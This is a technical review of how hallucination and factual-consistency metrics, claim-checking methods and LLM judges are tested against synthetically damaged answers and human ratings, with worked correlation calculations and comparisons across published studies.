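Gharsallah and colleagues do not state which method they used in either version of their paper, but their results strongly suggest a pooled Pearson correlation and a per-question Kendall correlation. For all nine metrics and judges they tested, the Kendall correlation is larger in absolute value than the Pearson correlation. For Ragas' factual correctness, Kendall is 0.95 and Pearson is 0.87. Kendall values are usually smaller when both correlations are computed on the same texts, as in the first two columns of the table above. Combining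 pooled Pearson with per-question Kendall would produce the pattern in the paper, as it does with the invented scores, where Pearson is 0.71 and Kendall is 0.89.

The Kendall values also seem too high to be pooled. The dataset has 100 texts at each of five levels, which makes 124,750 pairs, 24,750 of them within the same level. If no two scores are tied, even a perfect metric has a pooled tau-b of only √(100,000 / 124,750), or 0.895. Three of the reported values are higher, between 0.94 and 0.96. Tied scores could raise the limit, but only if the metric gave nearly the same score to every answer at a level. Because the average Ragas score falls steadily from level to level, its Pearson correlation would then also be close to 1, but it is 0.87.

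This explanation fits Gharsallah and colleagues' project blog, which describes the high Kendall values as showing that the metrics "nearly always get the answer ranking right". The project's code repository, *TruthEval*, includes the evaluation files for the metrics and the judges, so readers can try to check the explanation by recalculating the values both ways.

The same metric could have a Kendall correlation of 0.95 within questions and 0.80 over a pooled dataset, which matters when comparing studies. We also can't conclude from the gap between Gharsallah and colleagues' Kendall and Pearson values that scores fall in the right order but in uneven steps, because the two formulas probably did not use the same comparisons.

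A common way to estimate a confidence interval is to draw many random samples from the data and recalculate the result for each. Because the versions of one answer are not independent, each sample should consist of whole questions with all their versions. Drawing individual texts would generally misstate the uncertainty.

### When a true answer counts as damaged

All these formulas assume that a metric's score should fall at every level. On Meta-Judge's scale for answers, that assumption conflicts with the definition of factual consistency. Level 1 answers simplify the reference and level 2 answers leave out a detail, but both are still true. A perfect checker that tested only whether the reference supports everything in the answer would score the six levels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

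With equal numbers of texts at each level, this perfect checker gets a Spearman correlation of 0.878. This is the same limit as for the one-name answers discussed earlier, but it applies here to answers of any length. Kendall's tau-b is lower. Six levels make 15 pairs, and the checker separates only the nine that combine a true level with a false one, so tau-b is 9 / √(15 × 9), or 0.775. A metric that scored the levels 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 would get 1 on both correlations, but it would be no better than the checker at detecting whether an answer contains a false statement.

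The scale therefore measures closeness to the reference, which combines accuracy with completeness. Eigler and colleagues have good reason to include both, because they want to replace human ratings of overall quality, and people mark down vague answers. Combining them becomes a problem when someone uses the scale to choose a hallucination detector.

To do well, a metric must both lower the score for omissions and treat every omission as less serious than every falsehood, as the scale does. The Sydney Opera House answers show that a reasonable metric can easily break the second rule. Suppose a claim-by-claim metric divides the reference into four claims: Jørn Utzon designed the building, its architect was Danish, Queen Elizabeth II opened it, and it opened on 20 October 1973. Precision is the share of the candidate's claims that the reference supports, and F1 also accounts for missing claims.

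| Level | Perfect yes/no check | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1: nationality, day and month missing | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2: architect's name missing | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3: wrong year | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4: wrong architect | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5: everything wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman, all six levels | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Spearman, levels 0, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

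F1 scores the level 1 answer below the answer with the wrong year, because the level 1 answer omits or only partly states two of the reference's four claims. This lowers F1's correlation to 0.64, although it gives the three false answers the same scores as precision. One example isn't enough to tell which metric is better in general, but it shows that the treatment of omissions alone can determine the ranking.

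Eigler and colleagues' results show signs of the same effect. They tested METEOR, a word-matching metric with an adjustable balance between precision and recall, on answers to the Czech questions. On text that Llama 4 Scout had damaged with the help of examples, the setting that favors recall had a correlation of 0.49 with the damage levels, and the setting that favors precision had 0.23. This is as one would expect if the shortened answers still consist mostly of words from the reference, since their precision then stays high. With human ratings, the two settings were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.55. Completeness therefore seems to matter to raters too, but far less than it does on the synthetic scale.

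Gharsallah and colleagues' pipeline mostly replaces facts instead of deleting them, so precision and recall tend to fall together and the problem is smaller. Still, their metrics do not all measure the same thing. The LLM judges are told to look for all essential points and lower the grade for omissions. TruthScore, their cheaper alternative to Ragas' factual correctness, measures only the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. If an edit makes a date vague, a judge that lowers its grade is following its instructions, but TruthScore could correctly stay the same.

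One remedy is to give each text two labels, one for the number of false claims and one for the number of missing claims. Levels 0 to 2 then test whether a metric responds to omissions, and levels 0 and 3 to 5 test whether it responds to falsehoods. A detector should respond only to falsehoods, while a metric of overall answer quality should respond to both. This requires checking the texts, because Meta-Judge's model writes each version separately and may leave out a detail when it was only supposed to get one wrong.

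A simpler option for existing datasets is to leave out levels 1 and 2. In the Opera House example, precision and F1 then have the same correlation. The perfect yes/no checker does worse than before, with a Spearman correlation of 0.775 and a tau-b of 0.707. Its lower score is now fair, because a test of severity should show that the checker can't distinguish a wrong year from a complete fabrication.

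If the user only needs a yes or no, severity doesn't matter and a correlation is the wrong measure. A better score is the AUROC between levels 0 to 2, grouped as true, and levels 3 to 5, grouped as false. A perfect checker gets 1. The AUROC between each pair of adjacent levels gives the same information in more detail, since a perfect checker would get 1 between levels 2 and 3 and 0.5 between every other pair.

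## What graded tests have found about metrics

Metrics that check claims one by one followed the damage levels more closely than LLM judges did on Gharsallah and colleagues' five-level answers. The table shows the results for their 500 texts. The ideal value for both correlations is −1.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
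| TruthScore | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| TruthScore | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

In TruthScore, a language model only splits the answer into claims. A small entailment classifier then decides whether the reference supports each one.

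Llama 3.3 70B appears in the table both as a judge and as TruthScore's claim splitter, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly. Its Kendall correlation was −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as a splitter, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Claim checking therefore isn't ahead just because GPT-4o-mini is a better model than the judges. Model size made less difference than method. TruthScore did about as well with a 12-billion-parameter model as with a 70-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 3 4B had a stronger Kendall correlation than Mistral Small, which is six times as large. Prometheus 2, which its developers trained specifically to grade answers, came last.

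### Does claim counting really beat judging?

The average Ragas score fell steadily from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4. Gharsallah and colleagues point out that the A4 score matches the 20% of facts that the pipeline leaves intact. The match is partly luck, because two opposing effects roughly cancel. More than 20% of the content survives, since the pipeline also leaves subjects and words from the question unchanged, and this raises the score. But one wrong detail makes a whole claim false, which lowers it. In the Korea answer, for example, A1 falsifies two of roughly four claims (the length of the occupation and the parallel) by changing two short phrases.

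The scale favors metrics that count false claims. Each level falsifies another group of facts, so these metrics measure almost exactly what the pipeline varied. A judge that weighs facts by importance is at a disadvantage. For example, it might give every version of the Senate answer a high grade because each one still names the Vice President.

The grading instructions may explain much of the remaining gap. The judges had to give a whole number from 1 to 5, with these definitions (shortened):

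- 5: entirely accurate and complete
- 4: factually correct, with very minor omissions or imprecisions
- 3: mostly correct, with some inaccuracies
- 2: multiple inaccuracies or significant omissions
- 1: mostly incorrect

An answer with a clear error can't get a 4, which leaves three grades for four damaged versions. A judge that applied the definitions literally could grade the five versions of the Korea answer 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1, because A1 already contains multiple inaccuracies. No pair would be in the wrong order, but three would be tied, so the judge's Kendall correlation would be −7 / √(10 × 7), or −0.84, almost the same as the best judge's result. If it gave A1 a 3, the correlation would be −0.95, equal to that of Ragas. A judge that used a scale from 0 to 100, or compared the versions in pairs, might have done much better, but the study tested neither.

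The judges were also small or old models, and none was GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the Ragas score. The results are good evidence that claim checking is the better way to count altered facts in an answer of a few sentences, but much weaker evidence that judges overlook errors.

### Summaries with a growing share of altered sentences

An older test had more favorable results for judges. Jing and colleagues replaced one to five sentences of five-sentence summaries with altered versions and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. Its average ratings covered almost the whole scale, falling from 4.90 for the original summaries to 1.06 when every sentence contained an intrinsic error and 1.29 when every sentence contained an extrinsic one.

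The first intrinsic error lowered GPT-4's score by 1.67 points, the second by 0.97 and the other three by 1.20 together. Extrinsic errors had a smaller effect at first, with the first lowering the score by 0.77 points and the second by 0.98. Because each further contradiction lowered the score less, GPT-4 would distinguish a clean summary from a slightly flawed one better than it would distinguish two bad ones.

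The rating of 1.29 also looks too low, since the extrinsic twins keep every original fact and the lowest grade was meant for summaries with mostly or entirely unverifiable content. A claim-by-claim metric would probably score these twins around 50%, which seems more accurate.

Each judge rated the summaries twice, once with an explanation and once with only a number. The table shows the average drop in rating for each additional altered sentence. The largest possible value is 0.80, which is a drop from 5 to 1 over five altered sentences.

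| Judge | Intrinsic, with reasons | Intrinsic, number only | Extrinsic, with reasons | Extrinsic, number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Asking for reasons made the two strongest judges more sensitive to both kinds of error, and GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to extrinsic errors, but it made the two weakest judges less sensitive. Jing and colleagues still conclude that giving reasons keeps a model "sharp", and they dismiss the weak judges' better results without reasons as unresponsiveness. This is hard to accept, because they count a steeper fall in scores as sensitivity for the other models.

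The weak judges erred in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original summaries an average score of only 2.62, while Claude 3 Haiku still gave 4.65 when every sentence was false. One of Haiku's explanations described a summary's several reservation changes as matching the source, although the customer had made none.

HHEM, a small entailment model from Vectara, detected contradictions (intrinsic errors) well but unsupported additions (extrinsic errors) poorly. On the same five-point scale, its score fell from 4.25 to 1.55 for intrinsic errors but only to 3.27 for extrinsic ones. The paper also reports an average extrinsic fall of 0.33 per step, which would make the last score 2.60, so one of the two figures must be wrong. By either figure, HHEM gave middling scores to summaries full of invented remarks. A company screening summaries with it would catch most wrong prices but might miss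 many unsupported additions.

### Statistics from inside the model

Some detectors use the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text, which takes little compute and requires no reference or source. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such statistics on graded errors made with a template instead of a model. A correct example reads "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and the program created three levels of error by adding larger and larger offsets to the answer. The wording stayed the same, so clumsy sentences or extra words could not affect the results.

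Llama 3.1 8B read each question and answer as if it had written the answer itself, and the researchers recorded its internal state. One statistic, the *hidden score*, is

HS = (1/m) × log det(H Hᵀ)

where *H* is a table with one row of numbers for each of the *m* tokens (words or parts of words). A high value means that the rows point in many different directions, which earlier research associated with hallucination. *Matrix entropy* measures a similar kind of spread. The *attention score* measures how much each token attends to itself rather than to earlier tokens.

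The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones, using whichever statistic did best in each case.

| Type of question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Year of a historical event | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting a word in a list | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Detection improved with the size of the error for every type of question. But these values are somewhat inflated, because Yeats and colleagues report the best of the model's 32 layers each time. The best of 32 layers would often score a little above 0.5 even if the statistic were useless, so the results for counting may be very weak evidence that it works.

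When the researchers mixed the three question types, even the largest errors were hard to detect. The statistics differ more between multiplication and history questions than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold works for both. This is an extreme case of the problem with pooled correlations.

Yeats and colleagues largely solved it by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, calculated the statistic *f* for all six copies, and computed

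f* = (f − μ) / σ

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation over the copies. A correct answer should have an unusually low value compared with its neighbors, whatever the subject. On the mixed questions, this raised the AUROC for the smallest errors to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy and to 0.89 for the attention score. So the model's internal state did contain information about correctness, but differences between subjects had hidden it.

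The correction requires knowing which words in a text are the answer and what the plausible alternatives are. These are easy to identify for a number in a fixed sentence, but much harder for a paragraph with a dozen names and dates.

The same experiment also included other kinds of damage. For multiplication, the hidden score and the attention score both had an AUROC of 0.00 on responses that repeated the answer with contradictory numbers, meaning that they rated every one of these as less hallucinated than the correct answer. Both reached 0.99 on responses that stopped early. Matrix entropy did the opposite, with 0.99 on contradictory responses and 0.00 on incomplete ones. The contradictory responses were longer than the correct ones and the incomplete ones were shorter, so the three statistics were probably measuring mostly length.

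### Edits that keep the facts

A metric's score may fall only because the wording changed, so a test also needs harmless edits as a control. Gharsallah and colleagues have only a partial control, the paraphrase at A0. Ragas scored it at about 1, so that amount of rewording had little effect on the score. But A1 to A4 change the wording further, and the test has no harmless edits with a matching amount of rewording.

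Ramprasad and Wallace ran a fuller test on six metrics that compare summaries with their sources. They used model-written summaries with known errors, along with versions that people had minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or otherwise reword summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should score the corrected summaries higher and the reworded ones about the same as the originals.

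Several metrics failed one or both parts of the test. Scores from QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, did not meaningfully improve after corrections, and neither did those from SummaC-Conv, a version of the SummaC entailment metric. MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to check or evaluate text, often gave lower scores when a sentence was reworded to express the same meaning with a "not". In one example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" became a sentence about the author not realizing that the test was on another day. GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors while rewording, so some of the lower scores could be justified. But a GPT-4o-mini judge consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed much less after the edits meant to be harmless, which suggests that most of those edits were harmless.

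Filler raised scores instead. Ramprasad and Wallace added "the document discusses", or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document, to the end of each summary. Neither addition contains a fact about the subject, but they raised the scores of SummaC-Conv and three trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. Some individual scores rose much more, such as MiniCheck's score for the false claim that water has a "structural memory", which went from 0.005 to 0.49. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores again barely changed.

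Adding true but irrelevant claims can also inflate scores based on claim counting. If one of two claims in an answer is false, precision is 50%, but adding two true, irrelevant claims raises it to 75%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this problem in VeriScore, a metric that checks claims against search results and gives credit for irrelevant and repeated ones. For methods that produce long responses, using a filter to remove irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on another set of questions. These drops are upper limits, since only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant. Graded tests that replace facts and keep the length constant can't reveal this weakness.

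Controls also change the conclusions about LLM judges. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested judges on 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless rewrites. GPT-4 Turbo made the damaged versions, and students checked every one. Some of the harmless rewrites were failed attempts at damage, which a quality check would otherwise discard.

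Without a reference answer, GPT-4 Turbo did poorly as a judge. When it graded one answer at a time, between 54% and 76% of the factual errors had no effect on the grade, depending on the instructions. It did worse when given detailed grading rules. When it saw the good and the damaged answer side by side, it still failed to prefer the good one in 42% to 63% of cases. Sometimes it mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't change the grade.

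A reference answer helped a lot. The table shows how often each judge withheld a perfect score when it had one.

| Judge | Factual errors | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 87% |
| Prometheus 2 | 38% | 62% |

Llama 3 70B caught the most errors of the three, but it also marked down 87% of the harmless rewrites, so a lower grade from it is little evidence of an error. Prometheus 2 penalized harmless rewrites more often than real errors, which fits its last place in Gharsallah and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the rewrites included essays and math solutions as well as factual answers.

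A more precise method is to compare each damaged text with its own undamaged version. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this for records of AI agents that look up test results and order treatment in a simulated hospital system. The measure is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where *b*₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the damaged record, *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct one, and *n* the number of pairs. A judge that flags everything gets 0.

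Six judges with downloadable weights saw either the agent's final answer alone or the full record. When they saw only the answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. For errors that left the answer unchanged, such as a skipped blood test, Δ was −0.01 because the correct and damaged versions looked identical. With the full record, Δ rose to about 0.8 for the same errors, and false alarms fell to between 6% and 8%. The judges that saw only the answer would have looked moderately competent if the test had reported only how many damaged records they flagged.

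### Tests with newer judges

Newer judges are clearly better when they have a source to check against, but they still miss errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one claim throughout a set of passages and let a model answer a question from them. In one case, they changed a reported rise in attendance at women's basketball games from 48% to 35%. This method puts a known error in an answer that the model wrote naturally. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answer against the original passages.

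The judges caught the error in 84.6% of cases when the answer adopted the false claim, but in only 66.7% when it gave both the true and the false version. False alarms seem to have been rare. People reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer without the planted error, and all were other real errors, mistakes in the labels or unclear cases. The judges caught errors in their own model's answers about as often as in other models' answers, with a difference of half a percentage point. This eases the worry about circular testing a little, at least when the judge is given evidence.

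Grading against a list of criteria works much less well. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one medical error at a time into answers by OpenAI's o3 and graded both versions on three medical benchmarks. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the criteria for each question, the original scored higher than the damaged version only slightly more often than chance, with a paired AUROC of 0.599. The most common result was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold dose error did not noticeably change the score.

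Ties were also the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 did the grading, so the grading model was not the main problem. A list of criteria can only detect errors in what it covers, and nobody can list every dose that an answer might get wrong. Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians who reviewed the test agreed that they were serious.

Farrow and colleagues then used a search engine to check claims one by one in 380 pairs that had tied. This found about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may really have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. Claim checking did very well in Gharsallah and colleagues' test, but there it had a correct reference to work from.

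Missing information is harder to detect than false information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. Across eight judge designs using a GPT model, the judges scored a note with an added or altered statement below its clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with a missing statement, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A Gemini model showed the same gap.

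The missing facts also had three grades of importance. The best design got 68% of pairs right for critical facts, 59% for supporting facts and 57% for minor ones, so accuracy rose only slightly with importance. Repetition mattered more, and accuracy fell to 53% when another passage in the note restated the missing fact.

Listing the facts in the consultation first, then checking whether the note contained each one, improved the detection of missing facts. In a single prompt, this method flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete notes. The best of the original designs flagged 8.3% and 6.5% respectively, which is little better than chance. A claim-based method similar to Ragas also started from the facts in the consultation, and it was better at finding missing statements than false ones.

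*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares claim splitting with ordinary judging more directly, using the same models for both. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. It considered the answer as a whole, split the answer into claims, or split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. Half of the answers were copies of the reference. The other half were common misconceptions in TruthfulQA and true but incomplete answers in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions.

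| Judge and method | TruthfulQA (false answers) | ASQA (incomplete answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole answer | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, answer split | 97.5% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reference split | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1, whole answer | 96.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1, answer split | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reference split | 97.3% | 93.3% |

The method made little difference for false answers. Splitting the answer into claims was better than judging it as a whole for all four models that Zhang tested, but by no more than about three percentage points. For incomplete answers, splitting the answer was clearly worse, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Splitting the reference worked best for these answers because it makes the judge check for missing information.

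The ranking also depends on how strict the labels are. The ASQA labels counted every answer with missing content as only partially supported. When Zhang labeled 60 answers by hand with a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than judging it as a whole for every model.

These results narrow Gharsallah and colleagues' conclusion but don't overturn it. With newer models, claim splitting adds little when the task is to recognize a false answer, and it can do harm when omissions count. But the TruthfulQA answers are either right or wrong, so they don't test whether a judge can tell an answer with three errors from one with five, which is where claim counting should help most. None of the newer tests adds errors to the same answer step by step, as the five-level test did. Repeating that test with a current judge, a finer grading scale and harmless edits as a control would show how much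 of claim counting's advantage remains.

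## Whether synthetic damage agrees with human judgement and real errors

A metric whose scores follow damage levels is only useful if it also works on the text that systems normally produce. Eigler and colleagues checked this by comparing how metrics performed on damaged text with how well they matched human ratings. Other researchers have run the same detectors on both planted errors and natural hallucinations.

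### Meta-correlation

Eigler and colleagues measure agreement with a *meta-correlation*, which is a correlation between two lists of correlations. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each metric *i*, calculate the Spearman correlation between its scores for ordinary system outputs and the human ratings of those outputs: r_hum(*i*) = ρ(scores, human ratings).
2. Calculate the correlation between the same metric's scores for damaged references and the negated damage levels: r_syn(*i*) = ρ(scores, −damage levels).
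3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists across all metrics: MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn).

An MC of 1 means the metrics rank in the same order on the damaged text as they do under the human ratings, and an MC of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

The table shows the calculation for four of the metrics that Eigler and colleagues tested on Czech questions. Qwen 3 30B wrote the damaged answers without being shown examples.

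| Metric | r_hum | Rank | r_syn | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.672 | 1 | 0.507 | 1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.629 | 2 | 0.361 | 3 | 1 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.626 | 3 | 0.387 | 2 | 1 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.478 | 4 | 0.134 | 4 | 0 |

MC = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. It is below 1 only because ROUGE-L and BLEURT swap places, although their correlations with human ratings differ by 0.003. Such a swap lowers MC by the same amount whether the difference in correlation is small or large.

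### Results by task

Eigler and colleagues used three generators, each with and without examples in the prompt, so every dataset has six meta-correlations. The table gives the lowest and highest for each dataset.

| Data | Lowest | Highest | Generator with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech questions | 0.777 | 0.956 | Qwen 3 30B, zero-shot |
| Slovak questions | 0.774 | 0.955 | Qwen 3 30B, zero-shot |
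| Ukrainian questions | 0.605 | 0.821 | Qwen 3 30B, zero-shot |
| MOCHA (English reading comprehension) | 0.211 | 0.872 | Qwen 3 30B, zero-shot |
| RoSE (English summaries) | 0.043 | 0.833 | Qwen 3 30B, few-shot |
| Czech–Ukrainian translation | 0.794 | 0.945 | Llama 4 Scout, few-shot |
| English–Hausa translation | 0.032 | 0.543 | Llama 4 Scout, few-shot |
| Xhosa–Zulu translation | 0.285 | 0.523 | Llama 4 Scout, few-shot |
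| English–Icelandic translation | 0.269 | 0.513 | Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot |
| English–Czech translation | 0.276 | 0.491 | Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot |

The damaged answers are a good substitute for human ratings on Czech and Slovak questions whichever generator writes them, but on MOCHA and RoSE, how well they substitute depends heavily on the generator. This is a serious problem because the people who most need synthetic data have no human ratings, so they can't tell whether their generator is good.

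In the worst summarization result, anyone relying on the synthetic test would have chosen a mediocre metric over a much better one. On summaries that Llama 3.3 70B damaged with the help of examples, the large version of BLEURT had the highest correlation with the damage levels, at 0.61, but it ranked 15th out of 28 metrics in correlation with human ratings. A version of METEOR agreed best with human ratings, at 0.71, but its correlation with this model's damage levels was only 0.30.

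The wording of the scale matters less, at least for Czech questions. Across five alternative sets of level definitions, the average meta-correlation was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the generator and whether the prompt included examples. The standard deviation was always below 0.06. Wording still has some effect, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.777 with the original zero-shot prompt but averaged 0.862 with the alternatives. Eigler and colleagues tried the alternatives only on Czech questions, where agreement was already high, and summaries would have been a harder test.

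### How much the agreement supports

Each meta-correlation uses 28 data points, which come from seven metrics with four settings each. BLEU, for example, appears with word sequences of up to one, two, three and four words. Settings of one metric tend to do well or badly together, so the 28 points contain much less information than 28 independent metrics would. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.37 with 28 independent points but about 0.79 with seven, and most of the translation results don't exceed 0.79.

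The best result holds despite this objection. Averaging the four settings of each metric leaves seven points for the Czech questions, and their meta-correlation is still 0.96 when Qwen generates the damage zero-shot. The two rankings differ only in that BERTScore and ROUGE swap third and fourth place.

Eigler and colleagues point out that a fault in ROUGE inflates the result for Czech–Ukrainian translation. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it fails on both the human-rated and the damaged translations. Its four settings therefore come last in both rankings, which makes the rankings look more alike. The effect is moderate, and Czech–Ukrainian remains the best of the translation results without ROUGE. The published correlations then give a meta-correlation between 0.67 and 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.95 when ROUGE is included.

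The low values for English–Czech translation may understate how well synthetic damage agrees with human judgement. Eigler and colleagues suggest that the systems for this pair are all so good that their outputs are hard to rank. The human data fit this explanation, because 22 of the 28 settings have a correlation with human ratings between 0.20 and 0.26. The order of those 22 is mostly noise, and no synthetic test could be expected to reproduce it. A 2022 version of COMET agreed best with human ratings, and it also came first on the damaged translations, or within 0.005 of first, with every generator and prompt. So a researcher who only wanted the best metric would have done well despite a meta-correlation below 0.5.

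An alternative to synthetic damage is to use the ranking of metrics from another dataset that has human ratings. For the Czech questions, the human ratings of the Slovak answers would work well, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two human-based rankings, slightly better than the best synthetic result. But the Czech ratings predict the ranking on MOCHA poorly, with a correlation of 0.35, and four of the six synthetic datasets do better. Synthetic damage therefore seems most useful when no similar dataset has human ratings.

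A high meta-correlation also doesn't mean that the correlations themselves are similar. BLEU-1 has a correlation of 0.478 with human ratings of the Czech answers, but between −0.10 and 0.13 with the damage levels, probably because it penalizes faithful paraphrases, as ROUGE-1 did in the Opera House example. For the RoSE summaries that Qwen damaged without examples, the correlation is higher with damage (0.658) than with human ratings (0.472). There is no simple correction, so a correlation with damage levels can't be used to estimate how well a metric agrees with people.

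Even the ranking can be badly wrong for an individual metric. One version of COMET doesn't use the reference, and its correlation with human ratings of the Czech answers is 0.10, the lowest of all 28 settings. On the answers that Llama 3.3 damaged without examples, it ranks seventh, at 0.37.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Eigler and colleagues did not test any hallucination detectors. All seven of their metrics are general measures of text quality, with no entailment model, claim-by-claim metric or LLM judge among them. The human ratings also measure something other than factual consistency, such as translation quality or, in RoSE, recall. The results are good evidence that damaged answers can show whether chrF is better than BLEU, but they provide no direct evidence about SummaC or Ragas.

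Replacing the synthetic labels with human ones is a more limited check. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) did this for 1,638 examples. CAP, a metric for open-ended answers, had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the synthetic labels and 0.70 with the human ones, so the synthetic labels seem to have been accurate enough. But both correlations were measured on the same texts, so comparing them doesn't test whether a metric would do equally well on errors from another source.

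### Planted errors and natural hallucinations

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, place a semi-natural category between benchmarks of natural hallucinations and synthetic ones. A semi-natural benchmark contains models' own errors, but its makers set up conditions that encourage them, for instance by withholding the passage needed to answer a question. Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors, because the data may reflect how it was made.

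#### Removing facts from medical conversations

BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations between doctors and patients in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*. For their Leave-N-out dataset, they damaged the source conversation and left its summary, a clinical note, unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each note into single facts and selected *N* of them, where *N* is the damage level. A language model then rewrote the conversation to remove those facts. For example, if the note mentions knee pain and the rewritten conversation no longer does, the note now contains a hallucination.

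Because the note stays the same at every level, its length and style can't reveal the errors. Medical scribes checked all 570 rewritten conversations and corrected 428 lines, or about 0.75 per conversation.

The second dataset contains errors that four language models made when they summarized conversations. Clinical experts marked each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or correct. *N* is the total number of errors. The dataset is arguably semi-natural because BN and colleagues varied the complexity of the prompts to induce errors, though they call these hallucinations natural.

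The table shows the Pearson correlation between *N* and the score for some of the 19 methods tested. The last column uses Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries. All values are absolute, so the table doesn't show whether a score moved in the right direction.

| Method | Facts removed | Models' own errors | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE (claims checked with an entailment model) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
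| SummaC-ZS | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore (a trained consistency model) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Claude counts the errors in one step | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Claude lists the facts in both texts, then compares them | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude lists the facts, BioBERT compares them | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

FENICE was the best method on the controlled errors but nearly useless on the models' own errors. BN and colleagues conclude that results on controlled hallucinations do not reliably predict results on natural ones. The meta-correlation between the first two columns supports this, since it is only about 0.09 for the nine existing metrics in the study. It is low partly because none of the nine correlated above 0.16 with the natural errors, and the standard deviations were around 0.05, so there was hardly a real ranking to predict.

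The meta-correlation over all 19 methods is higher, at about 0.55, because the methods that compare two lists of facts were near the top on both datasets. BN and colleagues developed these methods on the controlled data and say the methods generalize well to real clinical errors. The drop in correlation from 0.43 to 0.36 is small, but the methods did not generalize to news. Their correlations on the BBC summaries were between 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.28 for AlignScore. A correlation of 0.36 is also too weak to rely on for checking individual medical notes.

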